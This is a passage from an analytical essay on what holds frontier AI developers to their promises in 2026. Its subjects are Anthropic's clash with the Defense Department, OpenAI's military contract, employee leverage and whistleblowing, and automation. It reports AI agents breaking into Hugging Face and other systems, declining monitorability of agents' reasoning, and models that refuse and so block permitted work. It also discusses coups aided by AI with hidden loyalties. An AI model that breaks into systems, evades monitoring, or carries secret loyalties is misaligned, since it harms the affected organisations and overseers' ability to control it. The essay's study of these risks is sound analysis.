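So far this is a prediction about frontier developers, and there are reasons to doubt that it will fully come true. A government can keep a company's data centres running and its lenders solvent while replacing its managers or restricting its models. Wide exposure also gives officials a reason to inspect developers before anything goes wrong, since an accident could cause the crash they fear. California sued OpenAI even though the state's budget relied on AI money, but it asked for penalties and changes in conduct that OpenAI could probably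 survive. A regulator would face a harder choice if the safest measure might also bankrupt the company.

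## Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department

A government whose economy relies on a developer may hesitate to restrain it, and can also use its power to press the developer to loosen its own restrictions. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to lift two restrictions on the military's use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government, until then a satisfied customer, tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and every business that supplies the armed forces.

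### Two limits in a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. The Defense Department cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The department's version of Claude had looser rules than the commercial one. The military could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

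Anthropic could do little to enforce these limits. It could not alter or shut down a model it had already delivered. It also could not see what the department typed into Claude, so p in the hostage formula was close to zero unless somebody inside the department disclosed a violation. Anthropic's training made Claude refuse some requests. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) says the court record describes refusals involving threat assessments and classified documents. But such refusals depend on how the model interprets a request, and they can also block permitted work.

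In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to replace all the restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Both sides then took public positions that made it harder to back down. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for one. The same month Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies.

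Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's role in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the court press articles identifying the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Defence officials took the question as a sign that the company was unreliable. Amodei told them that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude, and Lin noted that the officials had not identified any attempt by Anthropic to stop it.

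### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. According to an account the government has not disputed, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude, but said that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes as normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its usage limits.

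Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. They could still work together as pressure, since the first would take away Anthropic's customers and the second its ability to refuse.

On 26 February Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, gave departments that relied on it six months to do so, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic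 answered that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose such a broad ban.

Anthropic's dependence on its computing suppliers made Hegseth's declaration especially dangerous. Those suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, the declaration would have made them choose between the Pentagon and a customer that rents their chips and sells nearly half its output through them. The government could have shut Anthropic down without passing a law or proving an offence.

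The formal letters that arrived on 4 March were much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. The same morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said "we are very close here".

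### Two laws, two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March.

In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law invoked in her court concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system. The evidence that Anthropic fitted this description was a four-page memorandum, which Michael finished one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael later told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but the government dropped this argument once it became clear that Anthropic could not do this. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president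 had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the other law. On 8 April it refused to suspend that designation while the case continued. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with having judges manage military supplies during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

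The majority's reasoning depended on the meaning of "manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a company manipulates its model by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. He did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a risk of this kind, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

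The two courts disagree about why the department acted. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms. In Lin's view, officials may stop buying from any AI supplier that insists on limits, but may not punish it to deter others. Under the appeals ruling, officials may also forbid other contractors to use the supplier's product in the department's work, even if the supplier has been open about the limits from the start.

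Both rulings stand for now. The department can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the appeals ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the judges would probably agree to rehear it, because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

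### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two closely match Anthropic's restrictions. OpenAI said it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company and had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk.

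The contract gives these limits a different legal form. It permits "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused, and then describes the uses that existing law and policy prohibit.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
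| Who could see a breach | The department | The department and OpenAI, through monitoring software and security-cleared staff |
| What the company could do about it | Withhold new models, but not switch off old ones | Block requests or end the contract |

The weapons clause forbids only what the department's own policy already forbids, so it might weaken if the department relaxed that policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. But the extract OpenAI has published gives a date only for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, and outsiders cannot verify the claim for the other laws and policies.

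The vague original terms drew widespread criticism (The Intercept, 2026), and on 2 March OpenAI announced a new clause on surveillance that covers personal data the government buys from companies. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement. The new clause is an improvement, and the need for it suggests that "lawful" had left a gap. But it prohibits only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, and one of Anthropic's worries was that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user had intended.

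OpenAI's terms are easier to enforce. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that the company controls and can update, so it could notice a forbidden use and stop it. OpenAI argues that running only in the cloud also keeps its models out of fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the device itself. This would prevent a drone from carrying the model, but it probably would not prevent a commander from using a model in the cloud to choose targets and then sending them to the drone. OpenAI would have to detect that use through monitoring.

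OpenAI claims its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. The companies are competitors, so neither is a neutral judge. Based on the published wording, Anthropic's terms prohibit more, while OpenAI's make it possible to detect a breach.

OpenAI may also find it hard to use its right to end the contract after seeing what happened to Anthropic, which only declined new terms. The appeals ruling does not clearly protect OpenAI either, because if training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, running software that blocks those tasks might too. The department once feared that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. OpenAI seems better placed to interfere in this way than Anthropic ever was, because it keeps control of its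 safety software.

### What the refusal cost

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the department had very little leverage purely as a customer.

The government had far more leverage through its power to punish Anthropic. Within days of Trump's order, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies dropped Claude or blocked access to it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about staying, and a partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of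 dollars".

Lin's injunction came 27 days after the announcement and prevented much of this. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian account, reports that Anthropic still puts its lost business in the billions, but no court has assessed that figure. Any loss was hard to see in the company's total sales, which kept growing quickly. The dispute also did not prevent the record share sale in November. The day after trading began, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. The shares fell that morning, but they were already falling when he spoke, so he cannot have caused the whole decline.

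Michael also said in the interview that Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used in weapons development. RedState, which is not sympathetic to the company, reports that Anthropic does allow it.

Unusually varied groups supported Anthropic. Those who filed arguments on its side in Washington included 149 former judges, retired military officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in October the former CIA director Leon Panetta joined calls for a rehearing. The wider public may see the matter differently from the organised groups that file legal briefs.

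The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In April, news outlets reported that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, had started using Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos that month. Trump signed the September accord with Anthropic and others four days after the appeals court upheld the designation. Anthropic's usefulness to some parts of the government probably limited how far other parts could act against it.

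### Why this promise held

Anthropic kept its two limits when it had good reason to expect heavy losses and did not know that a judge would step in within a month. This is the clearest example so far of a frontier developer keeping a promise under severe pressure, and it counts against the view that developers always abandon such promises once they face heavy losses.

Nothing outside Anthropic forced it to keep refusing. The Defense Department wanted the limits removed, the Americans they protected had no say in the contract, and Anthropic could have signed at any time. But the promise was specific, and a breach would have been visible immediately because the department would have had good reason to announce that Anthropic had accepted its terms. Amodei had also publicly staked his reputation on the issue. And unlike a pause in training, the refusal did not require Anthropic to let competitors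 build better models first.

The pressure had some effect, since Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the talks. The outcome also depended heavily on the courts. If Hegseth's wider order had stood and the cloud companies had obeyed it, Anthropic might have had to choose between keeping the two limits and surviving.

### Who spoke for the public

In this dispute, elected leaders and the officials they appointed demanded that Anthropic drop a safeguard. In most disputes over AI safety, critics fear instead that a company will put its profits ahead of the public.

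The government argues that voters choose who commands the armed forces and did not elect Amodei. On this view, Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, and a supplier should have no further say within those limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier selling a product essential to military missions while keeping control over lawful uses of it. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials could call the company for permission if they needed an exception, which a commander would not want to do during an attack. Allowing one company to build its ethics into military software could also let a company with worse ethics do the same.

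The department also denied wanting what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, the limits would have restricted the department little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to set them.

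Anthropic accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that restricting AI to "lawful" uses offers less protection than it used to. Amodei wrote to the department that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Agencies could lawfully acquire millions of scattered records but lacked the staff to read them all. A model can now combine those records into a profile of each person. Legislators never had to decide whether to permit this, because nobody could do it before. On weapons, Anthropic made the narrower claim that Claude was not reliable enough to decide whom to kill. As the manufacturer, Anthropic is well placed to judge that, although it would also take the blame for a mistake.

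The government's argument is strong against a company that claims a veto over policy, but weaker against one that declines to sell a particular service and offers to help find a replacement. An electoral mandate lets officials choose their suppliers, but it does not obviously let them ruin one that says no, and even the D.C. Circuit upheld something much smaller than what Trump and Hegseth had announced. Anthropic's argument is also weak, because if the law is out of date, the public's remedy is a new law, and two clauses that the company could drop from a private contract whenever it liked are a poor substitute. OpenAI has since come to a similar view. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports legislation on the riskiest military uses and says companies should "help inform those decisions,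 not make them alone".

### When another supplier is ready

Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of two uses but could not prevent other AI from being used for them. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts that Hegseth and Altman announced their agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Claude by October.

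A buyer with several possible suppliers needs only one to agree. Suppose four companies could do the work, and each has an 80% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41,

so the government finds a willing supplier about 59% of the time, even though each company is likely to say no. In practice the odds are probably worse for anyone relying on refusals. The first company to refuse leaves a larger contract for the next one, and punishing it shows the others what a refusal can cost.

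Anthropic's refusal may still have influenced the terms OpenAI agreed to. Because of the dispute, people read OpenAI's contract unusually closely, and OpenAI added its clause on surveillance three days after signing. Without the refusal, there might have been less criticism and no such clause. Nobody can prove this, but a refusal can make a competitor offer stricter terms even when it doesn't stop the sale.

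The department's ability to replace Anthropic also weakens part of the government's complaint. A company that the department can replace within months has no veto over the armed forces, as Hegseth implied when he told Amodei how many other suppliers he had. The objection to private control would be much stronger if one developer had a model that no other could match. That developer's refusal would protect the public most if its judgment was good, but it would also give an unelected company the most power over the state.

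## Employees' leverage over developers, and whether it will last

The Defense Department expected to replace Anthropic within months. A developer could not replace its best researchers that quickly, because few people know how to train a frontier model and competitors are trying to hire them. In theory this makes employees a strong check on the developer. They see test results and internal messages that outsiders don't, which raises p, the chance that somebody detects a breach. They can also take their skills to a rival, which raises L, what the developer loses afterwards.

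The threat of departures has stopped at least one plan at OpenAI. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation that describes a plan from the company's early years to make governments compete to fund OpenAI, so that a country that held back would feel endangered. Executives dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, an OpenAI employee at the time, said that losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman says he was not serious about the plan.

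Some employees have much more leverage than others. Losing a researcher who trains new models may delay the next product, whereas losing one who studies how models might deceive people may even speed it up. Holmstrom and Milgrom's distinction between work that is easy to measure and work that is hard to measure therefore applies to resignations too. The people most likely to object to a dangerous release are often those whose departure would do the least visible damage to the business.

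### Reasons to stay quiet

Developers pay their staff partly in shares, which gives employees the same interest in growth as other investors. Suppose an employee holds $4 million of shares, and a hasty release would raise the company's value by 5% but add a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that destroys the company. His shares would gain $200,000 from the release, against an expected loss of $4,000 from the accident. He may have better reasons to fear the accident, but the risk to his savings gives him almost no reason to object.

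Staff have been most united when their demands also served their financial interests as shareholders. More than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. His return also looked likely to rescue their share sale. An OpenAI researcher quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* guessed that only 8–10% of staff at frontier companies had signed a July 2026 petition asking the US government to pace AI development. The two requests differed in many other ways, and some employees may have disagreed with the petition.

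Owning shares in a developer does not always stop people from opposing it. In 2025, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov filed a declaration supporting Musk's lawsuit against the company, although much of his life's savings was still in OpenAI shares and he expected to lose money if Musk won. He called OpenAI's charter a "smoke screen" for attracting and keeping idealistic staff (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). He was working for Anthropic by then, so his current employer had no reason to object.

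Self-selection weakens the check further. People who think a developer is reckless may never apply, and employees who come to think so tend to leave, which can leave the developer with a contented staff. Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the members who care most about an organisation's quality leave first, it loses the people who would have complained most effectively. After Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned in May 2024, at least eight more researchers left within about three months, according to Fortune (2024).

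Employees who leave can also intensify the race they worry about. Those who left OpenAI to found Anthropic built OpenAI's closest competitor.

### The exit agreements of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or acknowledge that they had made the promise. It told them they would lose their vested shares (shares they had already earned) if they refused to sign. The penalty also applied to anyone who signed and then spoke out.

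This was a hostage in Raub's sense, except that the developer held it and the employees stood to lose it. It met the condition pH ≥ G better than most safety promises do. OpenAI would notice public criticism immediately, so p was high, and H could be most of an employee's savings. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. Nobody knows how many former employees signed and kept quiet, so the shortage of complaints before 2024 is weak evidence that former staff had nothing to complain about.

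The news site Vox revealed the terms in mid-May. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying he was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then published leaked company documents. According to Gizmodo, they showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the terms, which suggests he did know.

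On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It removed the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and released people from that promise unless the company had made the same promise to them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). No court or regulator had ordered these changes. OpenAI made them about a week after the first report, while current staff were complaining and several researchers were leaving. This is good evidence that employees have leverage when a grievance is specific, public and affects nearly all of them.

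### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's compute

The same researchers had much less success with a promise that mattered more to the public. In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike to work out within four years how to control AI far more intelligent than people. It pledged "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The *New Yorker* put the potential value of that computing power at more than $1 billion.

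OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20%. Its budget came out of the ordinary quarterly allocation, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team later told the *New Yorker* that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

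Most of these sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both publications. But Leike said publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. The *New Yorker* also reports that when he complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him the commitment had never been realistic. There is strong evidence that OpenAI did not deliver what readers of the announcement would have expected.

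It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the exact terms, because the pledge was so loosely worded. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learnt whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then tripled, 5% of the old amount would be

5% ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7%

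of the new one. On the most lenient reading, then, a share of 1–2% of the later total might just comply. The announcement also expected other teams to contribute to the problem, so OpenAI could count their computing too. A promise of a stated number of chip-hours each quarter to a named team would have left none of this room.

The timing fits the pattern of time inconsistency. OpenAI benefited from the pledge immediately, because the announcement was also a recruitment advertisement and Leike later called it "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI had to provide the computing power later, when its products needed the same chips.

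The team knew about the shortfall but had no contract to enforce. Kahn's sources said the team had depended on Sutskever to argue for its share, and he stopped working at OpenAI after voting to dismiss Altman. Five sources said the shortage then got worse, though another said it had existed from the start. Leike made the problem public when he resigned, but this did not get his colleagues the chips.

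### What followed Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) stresses that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it was inadequate given the pressure it was under. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

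Coxon had joined Anthropic only in May, partly because he thought it more open about safety than OpenAI. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety job, but decided that even this would make him "complicit in the race". Employees like him, who have scarce skills and do not want to work for a rival, should worry a developer most.

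Events moved quickly after he left, but many had begun earlier. NDTV (2026) recounts that summer's calls for a slowdown, and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* covers the days after the resignation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | Anthropic calls for slowing or suspending AI development |
| July | The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face becomes public |
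| Late July | Altman says developers may need to slow down voluntarily |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says Coxon is right about the danger; Anthropic discloses a fourth break-in by its models |
| 11 September | Altman says OpenAI is considering slowing down |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace; Altman and Musk agree |

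Amodei attributed his new caution mainly to AI's growing ability to improve itself and to the Hugging Face attack. Altman said that slowing down had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks. Both men had reason not to credit a critic who had just quit, but their earlier statements support their accounts. The resignation may have brought the announcements forward by days or weeks, but it is much less likely to have caused them.

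Its effect on Congress is similarly uncertain. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that Coxon's letter drew more than 100 million views and credits it with uniting three senators behind one bill. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that a week after he resigned, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. But Hawley and Blumenthal had already published a joint plan for regulating AI in 2023, so the letter added urgency to an existing cause.

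Coxon's clearest achievement was drawing out information. Hubinger replied publicly that he himself put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning making sure that it does what people intend. Coxon's influence came from what he could tell people rather than from the work he withdrew, because Anthropic can train models without him. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he knew his departure would not slow the race.

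### How far the law protects those who speak

Hubinger kept his job after saying this, but three safety researchers at OpenAI, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, lost theirs around the start of October 2026. The company suspected them of giving confidential information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing messages in some of their chats with that person, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

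OpenAI says an investigation found a "significant breach of trust" and that its firing of three safety researchers had nothing to do with raising safety concerns (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026). Korbak, one of the three, had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says managers told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job" (post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

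Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Developers have good reason to protect their designs, since a leak could help every competitor go faster, and Anthropic also forbids staff to share model architectures with METR. But some of the researchers' warnings were about new architectures that might be harder to monitor, so the same facts could be both a trade secret and a safety problem. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, argues that remaining staff can no longer tell what they are allowed to say. Employees who are unsure will probably say less than the rules allow.

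A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team. According to Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*, he had sent directors a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient", and OpenAI accused him of leaking a planning document that he said contained nothing sensitive.

American law does little to settle such cases. Sayidali and colleagues write that the general federal whistleblower statute covers government employees, while private employees are mostly protected only if they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states protect only people who report a breach of the law, and building a dangerous model may not be illegal. California's SB 53 covers warnings about AI, but only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion of damage. An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack, a break-in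 at one company, might not have qualified for this protection.

A bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would protect AI staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop employers from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). New York's city council is considering its own whistleblower bill. At a council hearing in October, Coxon testified and an OpenAI executive said the company had strong policies against retaliation, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees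 as City Weighs Guardrails*.

Even under a good statute, an employee would have to show that he lost his job because of his warning, while the employer held most of the records. The statute might also not protect someone who took a concern to a private evaluator such as METR instead of a government official.

### If developers stop needing people

All this leverage depends on a developer needing its staff. Three works published in 2025 argue that people's importance to institutions is temporary, and that people will lose much of their protection as their importance declines.

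*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, observes that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, institutions that replace people will outcompete those that don't. Wealth and influence then collect in institutions that depend less on anyone's goodwill, and these institutions can use their influence to weaken the laws and elections that still protect people. This can happen without anyone intending it or any AI rebelling.

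In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare the problem to oil wealth. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its schools because its income doesn't depend on educated citizens. Drago and Laine expect companies to replace workers from the bottom of the hierarchy up, beginning by hiring fewer juniors. At a developer, this would leave a shrinking group of senior people whose objections still mattered.

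Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider deliberate abuse in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone who seizes power illegally needs many people to carry out orders, and those people may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. AI systems trained to obey one leader would not refuse, and somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that others used. The plan to play governments off against one another failed at OpenAI because employees were ready to resign. An AI workforce could not make that threat unless its developer had allowed for it. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train models not to help with coups, and outsiders to check for hidden loyalties.

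Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers but treated them brutally, because those workers could not leave. Employees can therefore lose leverage by losing their outside options as well as by losing their usefulness. If every developer automates the same job at about the same time, the people who did that job cannot move to a rival.

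Even partial automation of employees' work can remove a developer's incentive to keep a promise. In the earlier example of reputation, a loss of 1 a year was equivalent to a loss of 19 today, enough to deter a breach that would gain 10. Suppose half of that annual loss came from staff leaving. If AI could replace them, the threatened loss would fall to 9.5, which is less than the gain of 10, so the developer would do better to break its promise.

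### How much developers needed people in late 2026

The leading AI developers still need their staff, even though AI already writes most of their code. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. If all its engineers walked out, at most about 12% of those changes could continue as before.

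The 88% figure counts a change as needing a human whether the person spent a week on it or two minutes. If each engineer steered ten times as many changes, the percentage could stay the same while the company needed far fewer engineers. Each remaining engineer would have more leverage, but there would be fewer people who might object, and executives could choose the engineers they kept more carefully.

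Revenue per employee is just as ambiguous. Even with a staff of 10,000, Anthropic's revenue of about $68 billion a year would come to $6.8 million per person, compared with about $1.9 million at Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2024. A high figure might mean the company hardly needs people, or that it would lose millions if one of them left. An employee's leverage depends on how much output would disappear with them and how soon someone or something could replace them, and average revenue does not measure either.

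Anthropic's November declaration about research automation concerned the company's overall pace, not whether models could replace its researchers, so it does not settle the matter either. Employees therefore still had considerable leverage at the end of 2026. Since the main evidence against this is a trend, they have good reason to use their leverage soon, for example by insisting on written protection for talking to outside evaluators.

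### What a developer without staff would still need

A fully automated developer would still need chips, electricity, customers and permission to operate. Anthropic's dependence on suppliers is growing with its computing bills, even if its dependence on researchers shrinks. A government can also shut off a data centre more easily than it can stop an idea from spreading among researchers.

But these partners are poor substitutes for conscientious staff. Suppliers want to sell more chips, and customers seldom see how a company builds its products. An official who can close a data centre still needs to know that something is wrong inside.

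The best answer to the argument is that voters' power doesn't rest on their labour. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care because they vote. Drago and Laine themselves point to Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has used the revenue largely for its citizens' benefit. On this view, timing matters a great deal, and rights that people secure before automation may survive it.

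Kulveit and colleagues would reply that votes can lose their influence even if everyone keeps the right to vote, for example if a few companies provide most of the tax revenue and shape most of what voters read. Retired people also live among working relatives who expect to retire one day, so their case does not show how a government would treat a population with no economic role.

Voters also need information about what developers are doing, and employees have supplied a good deal of it. Employees, rather than OpenAI, disclosed that the company's safety team was short of chips. Anthropic's head of alignment science admitted, at a time the company did not choose, that it had no plan for superintelligence. If AI systems take over employees' work and nobody trains them to report such things, legislators will have to get the information through compulsory disclosure or from inspectors with access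 to the systems.

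## Promises among rivals to slow down together

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause mainly because a developer that stops alone falls behind. If several developers slowed down together, none would have to fall behind, but each would have to trust the others to keep their word. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all said they favoured a slower pace. They have announced no joint limit since, and American competition law may forbid one.

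### Two games that look alike

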